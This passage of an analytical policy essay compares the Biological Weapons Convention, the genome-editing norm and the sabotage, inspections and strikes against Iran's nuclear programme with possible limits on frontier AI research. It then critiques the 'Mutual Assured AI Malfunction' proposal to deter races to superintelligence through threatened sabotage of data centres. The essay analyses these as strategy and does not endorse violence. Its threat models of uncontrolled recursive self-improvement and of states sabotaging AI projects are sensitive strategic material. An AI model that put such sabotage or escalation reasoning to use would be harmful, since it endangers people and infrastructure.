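Insiders supplied the missing evidence. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected in 1989, and Alibek followed three years later. Wampler and Blanton note that the programme went further than even the Reagan administration had alleged, though many scientists had thought its accusations overblown. Whistleblower schemes proposed for AI research would likewise rely on insiders for evidence.

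Western inspectors visited some Biopreparat sites in 1991, but Alibek told Congress that the programme was still running then and that the Soviet side hid the evidence as best it could. Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, had been Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992 he admitted to President George H. W. Bush that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and that the outbreak had come from a weapons site. He banned the programme in April and repeated the admission publicly in May.

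That September Russia promised the United States and Britain access to its biological facilities, but it never opened the military ones. Since Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia has again claimed that the Soviet programme was purely defensive. Zilinskas fears that parts of the programme survive.

### Why the verification talks collapsed

In 1995 the treaty's members began negotiating a protocol to make compliance easier to check. The 2001 draft would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories, and would have provided for visits to a random selection of them and investigations of suspected violations.

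On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that no changes could save it. *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001) contrasts the draft with the treaty on chemical weapons. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment, so a state can declare them all and an undeclared plant arouses suspicion. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors would have visited only a small fraction of such facilities, mostly in countries that nobody suspected, and their visits could have exposed commercial secrets and American biological defences. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information.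 If he was right, biology is a harder case than the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, because no level of access would have been enough.

Supporters replied that he was applying the wrong standard. The Arms Control Association argued that nobody had designed the protocol to meet American officials' definition of verification, which is catching every significant violation in time. The Clinton administration had backed the talks in the hope that more openness would deter cheating. Whitehair and Brugger write in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the United States was the only country at the talks that did not support the protocol.

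Ward thinks the talks would have failed anyway. Russia wanted fixed quantities below which inspectors would presume a state innocent, and wanted to exclude evidence from defectors. Iran and other states demanded an end to Western export controls on biological equipment. No one can know whether these states would have dropped their demands at the end, because the American rejection came before they had to decide.

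Governments are still discussing the problem. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported after an August meeting that a working group had five negotiating days left to agree on recommendations for a 2027 conference, including on verification. In December the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that the treaty still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

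### How far algorithm research is similar

A ban on AI research could also be defined by purpose, so that it covers methods nobody has invented yet, as the 1972 treaty covers new microbes. But a company could describe almost any experiment as safety research, much as Soviet scientists could describe theirs as vaccine research. An inspector looking at the data centre could not have told whether the AI agents in Anthropic's April 2026 experiment were making a model safer or more capable.

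AI is easier to monitor at a later stage, because frontier training needs big data centres, which are fewer and more conspicuous than biological laboratories and in this respect more like Mahley's chemical plants. American AI researchers also change employers and criticise their companies in public, which Soviet biologists could not do. Chinese researchers have less freedom to speak out, so under a treaty that relied on insiders, American violations would be more likely to come to light than Chinese ones.

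However, cheating would probably do more harm under an AI agreement. The Soviet lead in biological weapons did the United States little harm, since American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A secret lead in AI could grow if the systems improved their successors. A government that suspected a rival of secret AI research would therefore have a stronger reason to start its own than the Soviet Union had in 1971.

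### What the treaty achieved

The United States and Britain had stopped developing biological weapons before the treaty existed, so the treaty did not cause those decisions, but it made them binding and harder to reverse. The United States destroyed its stocks, and no government now openly claims a right to have biological weapons.

This norm also affected the Soviet Union. Zilinskas points out that by hiding the programme, the Soviets gave up any chance of using it to deter enemies. Western governments could accuse them of breaking a promise, and Alibek says that this pressure and the prospect of inspections led them to dismantle much of their anthrax production at Sverdlovsk in the late 1980s. When Yeltsin wanted to end the programme, he could present doing so as keeping Russia's word. But the treaty did not stop Soviet research, and it was most reliable in binding states that had already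 lost interest in the weapons.

### The norm against editing future generations

Scientists and governments have had more success in restraining heritable genome editing, a kind of civilian research. It changes the DNA of an embryo that becomes a child, who can pass the change on. No worldwide treaty forbids it, but more than 70 countries do. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to proceed until scientists had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed.

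In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable a gene that HIV uses to enter cells. A third child was born the next year. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but had not alerted the authorities, and the news broke when a journalist found his entry in a Chinese register of clinical trials. His university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues. He left prison in 2022 and went back to research. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime.

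The biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he wanted to do something similar, but Russia's health ministry called it premature and he did not proceed. By the end of 2025 nobody else had publicly reported such a birth.

This success is due in large part to the low stakes. An edited child gives a state no military advantage. The market for editing has also been small, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The norm lets scientists edit embryos in the laboratory as long as nobody starts a pregnancy, whereas a limit on frontier AI would restrict the research itself. But commercial interest is growing. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether heritable editing can be made safe, and companies like it will put more pressure on the norm than He Jiankui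 did.

He Jiankui had hoped for fame, and the prospect of prison has probably deterred others with the same ambition. Punishment worked because the Chinese government gained nothing from his experiment and was willing to prosecute him. In the Soviet Union, the government ordered the forbidden research and protected the people who did it. If governments come to see frontier AI research as a source of national power, they will have the same reason to protect researchers who break an agreement.

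## Sabotage, inspections and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme

When a government protects research that other states want stopped, those states can try to stop it themselves. The United States and Israel have tried this against Iran with sabotage, assassinations and finally open war. Between 2016 and 2018 the United States also took part in an agreement that included inspections, so Iran is a rare case where force and agreement can be compared as ways to restrain the same programme.

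Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002. Enrichment plants spin uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges to concentrate uranium-235. Iran has always said it wants fuel for peaceful reactors. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe Iran halted a warhead project in 2003, though Israel suspects it preserved parts of the work.

Analysts measure the danger by breakout time, or how long Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to. Building a working weapon would take longer. Breakout time determines how long other governments have to act, but they can use that time only if they notice that Iran has started.

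### Stuxnet and the first killings

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Journalists have traced it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has admitted responsibility. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges, and most analysts attribute much of that loss to the worm.

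Estimates of the delay vary widely. Obama administration officials told The New York Times that Iran had lost 18 months to two years, but their government had probably run the operation, so they had a motive to think well of it. The researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued in 2013 that the evidence did not support their estimate, because Iran's enrichment capacity had grown during the period. She also argued that the attack may even have helped Iran, because Iran learned from it how to protect its plants. In any case, Iran kept expanding its programme. It began enriching to 20 per cent in February 2010, and by late 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges, twice as many as before the sabotage.

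Between 2010 and 2012 assassins also killed four Iranian scientists. Iran blamed Israel, which did not comment. A fifth target, Fereydoun Abbasi, survived a bomb in November 2010 and became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation a few months later. There is no reliable estimate of how much the killings delayed the nuclear programme. They did not visibly slow enrichment, but any effect on weapons research would have been much harder for outsiders to see.

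Some American officials saw the sabotage mainly as a way to gain time for sanctions and diplomacy, and to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. On that view, the operation was not a failure even though Iran doubled its number of centrifuges, because negotiations followed.

### The limits of 2015

On 14 July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany. Iran accepted limits on enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium only to 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium gas at that level. It cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, of which some 5,000 could enrich uranium, and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia.

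The permitted stock contained about 7 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's threshold for a first bomb. The US government estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to a year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years and would have started to expire in January 2026.

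Inspectors also gained access well beyond the normal audit of nuclear material. They could monitor centrifuge workshops and uranium ore, which made it harder for Iran to equip a secret plant. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) puts the cost of monitoring the agreement at €10.4 million a year.

Critics correctly objected that the limits were temporary and that Iran could keep developing better centrifuges in the meantime. Supporters answered that a decade of inspected limits was worth having, and that governments could use the time to negotiate an extension.

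### After the American withdrawal

President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement on 8 May 2018 and brought back sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then began to abandon them in stages. The agreement had restrained Iran for a little over three years.

More covert attacks followed, and Iran responded by escalating. In November 2020 assassins killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the founder of the old warhead project. Within a week Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 per cent and threatened to curtail inspections. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its commitments altogether. That April saboteurs cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching to 60 per cent for the first time. Iran might have taken these steps anyway to gain leverage over sanctions, but each attack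 gave Iranian hardliners an occasion to press for them.

In June 2022 Iran removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement. The IAEA said it could never restore its record of how many centrifuges Iran had made. This loss will complicate any future deal, because inspectors would have to search for hidden centrifuges without knowing how many exist.

By June 2025 Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges installed, many of them faster than the models it had in 2015. It also had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That amount contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, the basis for the common estimate of ten bombs.

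By the time a plant has enriched uranium to 60 per cent, it has done most of the work needed to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of other isotopes to remove for every atom of uranium-235. At 60 per cent, only two remain for every three atoms of uranium-235. The US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in May 2025 that breakout would take less than a week, according to Legis1.

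Iran had also gained knowledge that no treaty could undo. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy*, written while governments still hoped to revive the deal, warned that progress in enrichment could soon make a one-year breakout time impossible to restore.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing that morning, and the visit never took place.

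The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the Israeli attacks lasted until 24 June. Together, the American and Israeli strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Israel also killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists, including Abbasi.

The best public estimate of the delay comes from Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), which cites people familiar with American assessments. Before the strikes, US agencies thought Iran could make the material and build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, so the strikes added about six months.

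That estimate may be too low because scientists were killed. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, said that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He thought the killings had made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. Someone who has built a device knows many things that nobody wrote down, and a successor may need a long time to rediscover them.

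Iran reacted by closing its sites to inspectors. The IAEA had already withdrawn its staff for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran declared the agreement void in November, on the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution about Iran's programme. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities?*, satellite images suggest that Iran repaired several missile facilities quickly but its nuclear sites more slowly.

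In February 2026 Iran wrote that normal inspections would be "inconsistent with Iran's essential security considerations", according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This explanation fits the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe, in which access that would reveal cheating also helps an attacker. The IAEA had visited the underground plant at Fordow on 10 June 2025, three days before the bombing began. Even if Iran believed that inspectors had passed on no information, it could see the danger of showing anyone what had survived.

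### The war of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with the head of the IAEA present to advise on inspections. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

This time they struck mainly conventional military targets, although satellite images showed damage to the entrances at Natanz and severe damage to a plant that makes heavy water for reactors. Early in May, after two months of war, American intelligence still estimated that Iran would need nine months to a year to build a bomb. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters that the remaining nuclear material was probably in sites too deep for American bombs to reach. US officials considered sending ground troops to seize it.

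In a memorandum signed in June, Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons, according to a later edition of the Congressional Research Service report. Within days, the two sides disagreed about what this meant for inspections. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reported that the IAEA's director general expected his staff to visit the enrichment sites, while Iran said they could come only after a final deal. Fighting resumed on 8 July.

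Later that month Trump threatened to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, another suspected nuclear site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says U.S. will bomb Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). A year earlier he had said that the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities. American analysts judged that bombing was unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

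In *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands*, Jakes (2026) reported in August that officials and experts thought the war might have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. Ellie Geranmayeh of the European Council on Foreign Relations said "the capability is largely still there".

In November Iran ruled out sending its enriched uranium abroad, as International Business Times' *Iran says its enriched uranium will stay in the country* (2026) reported. The IAEA still did not know where the Isfahan plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

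The United States and three European governments complained on 19 November that the IAEA had lost track of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. According to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country and that Iranian expertise would allow the damaged sites to be rebuilt. Press TV is a state broadcaster and Eslami had good reason to sound confident, but the IAEA couldn't check his claim.

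### Delay by agreement and delay by force

The agreement added nine or ten months to breakout time, and the 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a complete bomb. These figures measure different things, so they don't by themselves show that the agreement gained more. What happened to the uranium and the inspectors is better evidence.

Under the agreement, Iran kept less than a third of a bomb's worth of uranium-235, in known places. After the strikes, it may have had enough for ten bombs, and the IAEA couldn't confirm where it was. In 2016, inspectors would probably have noticed a breakout within weeks, leaving other governments most of a year to respond. If Iran started building a bomb in secret today and worked unnoticed for six months, other governments would have only three to six months left, even on the American estimate. Spies might notice sooner,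 and Israeli intelligence has clearly penetrated Iran deeply, but governments can't rely on that.

There is still a serious case for force. Since June 2025 outsiders have known of no working enrichment plant in Iran, whereas the agreement let Iran run 5,000 centrifuges and its limits would have begun to expire in January 2026. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and others argue that Iran would find it harder to protect a rush to build a bomb now that it has lost much of its air defence. Iran still has no bomb more than twenty years after its programme came to light.

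The credit force deserves for this depends on what Iran was trying to do. If Iran had decided to build a bomb, the sabotage and the strikes may have prevented one. If it wanted only the ability to build one, as US intelligence has generally believed, then for most of this period the attackers were delaying a bomb that Iran had not decided to build. Iran might now decide to build one, since the war showed that being close to a bomb did not protect it. No public evidence shows that it has decided either way.

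Force also cost far more than inspections. The US Defense Department estimated in November 2026 that the war had cost it $48.3 billion, compared with the IAEA's €10.4 million a year. The comparison is rough, because the war had other aims and the agreement gave Iran valuable relief from sanctions. The war also killed thousands of people and caused a global fuel crisis when Iran blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil.

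On balance, the agreement restrained Iran better while it lasted. Its great weakness was that one American president could leave a deal that another had negotiated. Sabotage appeals to governments partly because it needs no such continuity or consent. But the governments behind it seldom admit what they did, so the public has nobody to hold responsible.

### Attacks on commercial data centres

During the war, Iranian drones also hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March 2026, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research organisation, called this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Amazon said the strikes had damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

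Cloud companies divide a region into zones so that if one fails, the others can take over. The strikes knocked out two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that the usual backup arrangements failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. The strikes disrupted banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery, according to the newsletter article *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Amazon warned of a "prolonged" recovery, and according to a later notice quoted in w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*, the region could not reliably run customers' applications. Iran later threatened 18 technology companies by name, including Nvidia.

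Drones far cheaper than the bombs used on Fordow disabled a large part of a cloud region, so data centres are vulnerable. But these buildings served ordinary customers, and no report suggests that the damage slowed any frontier AI project. The US military ran an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's cloud but did not disclose whether the attacks had affected its work. A company could move urgent computing elsewhere if it had enough spare chips. The attacks show that a state can interrupt computing by force, but they do not show that it can hold back research.

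### How far AI resembles the Iranian programme

Frontier AI research most closely resembles Iran's nuclear programme in its physical facilities. The large data centres used for frontier training mostly stand above ground. A state that expected an attack could disperse them or put them in tunnels, as Iran did with its plant at Fordow, but cooling and powering them there would cost a great deal. Even a failed sabotage campaign could therefore slow AI research by making it more expensive. It would also push the research into places that are harder to monitor by satellite or inspection.

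Damage to data centres might last longer than the damage to Iran's nuclear programme. Iran could make its own centrifuges and replaced the ones it lost to Stuxnet within months, but a state cut off from foreign chip suppliers might need years to re-equip a ruined data centre. Such a delay would hurt China more than the United States, because American companies can buy chips from Taiwan, although a war over data centres could well interrupt Taiwan's production.

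The results of AI research are much harder to destroy than uranium. Bombing wrecked Iran's plants but left it with a stock of uranium on which most of the enrichment work had already been done. A trained AI model also stores past work, but anyone who has the file can copy it. Iran could ship its uranium to Russia in 2015, and inspectors could weigh what remained. If a government handed over a model, nobody could be sure that it had not kept a copy. Better algorithms are even harder to surrender or destroy.

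Killing AI researchers would be murder whether or not it slowed the research, and the Iranian case gives little reason to think it would. Iran's weapons specialists were a small group with rare practical experience, so each death might set the work back. AI researchers are civilians who work in many countries. An attacker would be killing citizens of friendly countries as well as rival ones, and the surviving researchers would still have the papers and the code.

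Iran also had a single programme, and no other state depended on its pace. In AI, an attack on one leading company would delay that company but might let the next one take the lead. To slow frontier research as a whole, an attacker would have to hit all the leading projects at about the same time, including those in its own country.

The most important difference is the danger of retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons and could not stop its opponents from flying over its territory, yet it disrupted the world's oil trade and hit data centres in neighbouring countries. The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities. In the nearest precedent, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964 and decided against it, even though China could hardly have struck back at the United States.

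Covert sabotage between the two countries would be less dangerous than air strikes, but Iran's experience is a poor guide to its effects. The victim would have far better intelligence and cyber defences than Iran had, and could sabotage the attacker's laboratories in return. Some strategists hope that fear of such an exchange would hold both countries back. The campaign against Iran offers little evidence on this, because it consisted mostly of attacks rather than threats.

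The Iranian case supports the claim that a stronger state with excellent intelligence can delay a weaker state's programme by months, perhaps by a year or two, if it is willing to attack again when the target rebuilds. The United States might be able to do this to a small country that started a frontier AI project in defiance of an agreement. There is no comparable evidence that the United States or China could do this to the other without consequences it would find unacceptable.

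## The proposal to deter superintelligence by threatening sabotage

The United States and Israel attacked a nuclear programme that Iran had already built. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper published in March 2025, proposed using the threat of such attacks to keep states from racing to superintelligence at all. It was written by three Americans: Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

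### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that a state has reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, whether or not it expects the rival to keep control of the AI. If the rival kept control, it could use AI scientists to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and it might learn to disable other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the AI could threaten everyone, including the rival's allies. Promises of peaceful use would not help much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics of the proposal, argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by such promises from the United States.

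States also have the means to sabotage AI projects, because frontier data centres and chip supplies are exposed and most laboratories guard their secrets poorly. Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that states will disable a threatening project before it succeeds. A government that expects this has less reason to start one, and because each side can threaten the other, both slow down.

The attacker would escalate in steps, from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally hostilities that go beyond AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks most wants to deter fully automated recursive self-improvement, which he calls an "intelligence recursion".

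The proposal assumes that a lead in AI can become decisive. Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China was only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a few months could become an enormous lead once AI does the research. Even then, nuclear weapons might protect the country that is behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to disarm a nuclear state, even if a superintelligence had planned the attempt.

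A state that is behind in AI has less need to attack the leader if it can catch up by stealing the leader's model. A defender of the proposal, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted such theft as a kind of maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft may make the balance of power safer, but it doesn't slow frontier research, because the leader keeps its model and the other state gains one.

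### A prediction and a recommendation

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes two claims, which Delaney separates in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*. The descriptive claim is that the threat of sabotage already exists and will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The prescriptive claim is that deterrence through this threat is the safest likely path, so governments should try to make it stable. Someone could accept the descriptive claim and still want governments to prevent the sabotage.

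In 2026 there was little public sign that either government thought in these terms. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, found that American officials expected to stay ahead, while Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model. In 2024 a US congressional commission had recommended a national project to reach AGI first, which makes sense only if the commission expected China not to stop it. Supporters of the prediction can answer that governments will pay attention once the danger is closer. That may be true, but it makes the prediction hard to test until then.

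The proposal recommends that states tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, and that they keep talking as the technology changes. It also recommends that they build data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Under the proposal, states should also avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer disrupt them, and add inspections over time.

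Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the proposal would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep models away from terrorists, yet open enough for rival states to watch and sabotage them. It would also be politically difficult, because an American president who deliberately left laboratories exposed to Chinese attack would be accused of giving in to blackmail.

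### The difference from nuclear deterrence

Under MAIM, a state attacks before its rival finishes its AI project, whereas a nuclear state can wait because it could still destroy its rival after being attacked. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including an unmistakable trigger, a known attacker and forces that survive a first strike. They find that most of the seven are missing or doubtful in AI.

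Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong standard. They write that MAIM is pre-emption, like the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, so it needs neither retaliation nor a known attacker. This answers some items on the list, but it also gives up much of the reassurance that comes from naming MAIM after mutual assured destruction. Mazarr, who works at the research institute RAND, argues that the Cold War superpowers avoided war with each other because neither could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make first strikes official policy. Iran is also an awkward model, since it rebuilt after sabotage and could not hit American cities.

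In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tested the proposal against general conditions for deterrence: outsiders must be able to see the forbidden step, the rival must believe the threat, and the attack must be able to stop the project. For MAIM, the attack must also come in time and must not start a wider war.

### Seeing the forbidden step

Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies would probably watch chips and data centres, which are poor guides to progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold warns that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence,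 or they might miss a new design that put China ahead. Each government would have a reason to encourage the second error by understating its progress.

The red line is unclear. AI takes over research task by task, and Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code while people direct the work. A company could move from there to full automation in steps that are each too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. Abecassis adds that general progress in programming also makes a model better at AI research, so a company can approach the line without intending to. Users can also improve a finished model in ways its developers did not foresee.

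Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague line can still deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has shut down the US power grid to find out exactly where that limit lies. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because a rival gains little from blacking out American cities in peacetime, while Hendrycks himself says the winner of an AI race could dominate the world. A rival therefore has more reason to test an uncertain limit on AI development.

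They also expect the threat of attack to give states leverage to demand inspections, which would make it easier to tell when a state has crossed the line. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because a state must be able to detect violations before it can credibly threaten to punish them, but under the proposal it can detect them clearly only after the threat has secured inspections. He proposes drawing the line much earlier, at advanced chip-making or the concentration of chips in data centres. Outsiders could see these more easily, but governments would have to give up some of the benefits of AI long before anyone had built a dangerous system.

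### Believing the threat

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that China could convincingly threaten American data centres. The 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell whether an incoming Chinese long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead.

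Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued in 2025 that neither country can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might succeed by hitting far fewer, because a handful of companies do most frontier research, but it would have to know which sites mattered.

Current norms also weaken the threat, because governments regard training a model as ordinary business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials come to understand superintelligence, and they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a state that seeks total dominance as the aggressor and a rival's threat to sabotage its project as self-defence. The threatened state would hardly agree, and it could promise massive retaliation for any sabotage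 and then protect its data centres. Wildeford and Delaney don't think this would obviously be riskier than a sabotage regime without agreed limits.

Threats are most credible at the lowest levels of escalation, because governments already spy on each other and break into each other's networks. It is unclear whether such attacks would be enough to deter a rival.

### Stopping the research

Sabotage usually delays a project without ending it. A company that discovers damage to a training run can go back to an earlier saved version. An attack on hardware would have to reach different kinds of chips operated by several organisations. In war games that Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both teams, but he never saw a game in which attacks halted development. These were only a few games, played by people guessing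 at future technology, but their results fit the Iranian experience.

A delay may not deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues argued that a state loses its project if it stops voluntarily and loses it if a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows the problem. Let V be the value of success, q the chance that attacks stop the project, c the project's cost and P any further harm the attacks do. If the state is certain to suffer attacks, it still gains by racing when

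(1 − q)V > c + P

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100, c is 5 and attacks stop four projects in five. The left side is then 20, so racing is worthwhile unless the further harm reaches 15. An attacker that can't stop nearly every project therefore has to threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project. Abecassis makes the same point in words, and warns that punishment is more likely than denial to lead to escalation.

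Hendrycks and Khoja argue persuasively that if states threaten only the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, a government that avoids those methods keeps the rest of its AI industry, so it would lose much less by stopping than it would in an attack. A government determined to keep racing would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. But this argument depends on the attacker being able to tell a recursion from ordinary research and to convince the rival that it can.

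Better algorithms weaken the deterrent over time. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if training became three times as efficient every year, a run that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could then do the same work at a small hidden site. The largest projects would still need conspicuous data centres, but a government might be able to take the forbidden step without one.

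### Acting in time without a wider war

Abecassis thinks a recursion might finish before outsiders could notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. Even on their estimate, officials would need part of that time to confirm what they had seen and try the milder attacks, and gradual escalation only works if the target has time to reconsider between steps.

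Haste makes mistakes more likely. Mazarr and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other with near-paranoid intensity. Arnold describes a possible spiral in which each government fears that the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, so each has a reason to attack first. Rendall and colleagues observe that covert sabotage could also lead both sides to enter a confrontation expecting to win, because a state might not know that cyberattacks had already weakened it.

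Successfully protecting laboratories from hackers could make matters worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if covert sabotage stopped working, deterrence would rest solely on the threat of missile strikes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the dangers the critics describe would arise in any race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would fear each other's projects even if nobody had written about MAIM, and that agreed red lines would at least make their reactions more predictable. This is a fair defence of talking to rivals about red lines, but a weaker one of leaving data centres vulnerable, since a state whose projects can survive an attack has less reason to panic.

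### A worked example

Suppose a state detects an unusual training run abroad and is 60 per cent sure that it crosses a red line. If it does and nobody stops it, the rival has an even chance of gaining lasting dominance, which the state counts as a loss of 100. An attack has an even chance of stopping the run. The state would count a wider war as a loss of 200. These numbers are illustrative.

If the state never attacks, its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30. An immediate attack halves this to 15 but adds the risk of war. If that risk is 5 per cent, the total is 15 + 0.05 × 200 = 25, so attacking is better than doing nothing. If it is 10 per cent, the total is 35 and attacking is worse. The two choices are equal at 7.5 per cent, but no adviser could estimate the risk of war that precisely.

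The state could also spend another month spying and attack only if the run proves dangerous. If a month is enough to find out, which is a generous assumption, waiting avoids the 40 per cent chance of attacking a harmless project. But by the end of the month the run may have passed the point where an attack can stop it.

| Choice | Expected loss, 5% risk of war | Expected loss, 10% risk of war |
|---|---|---|
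| Never attack | 30 | 30 |
| Attack now | 25 | 35 |
| Wait a month, 20% chance of being too late | 22.8 | 27.6 |
| Wait a month, 60% chance of being too late | 26.4 | 28.8 |

At the higher risk of war, waiting is best in both cases, but at the lower risk it is best only while the chance of being too late stays below about 44 per cent. Rapid recursive self-improvement raises that chance, so it pushes a state towards attacking on weaker evidence. The best argument for an escalation ladder is that a minor act of covert sabotage might do better than any of these choices if it slowed the training run with little risk of war.

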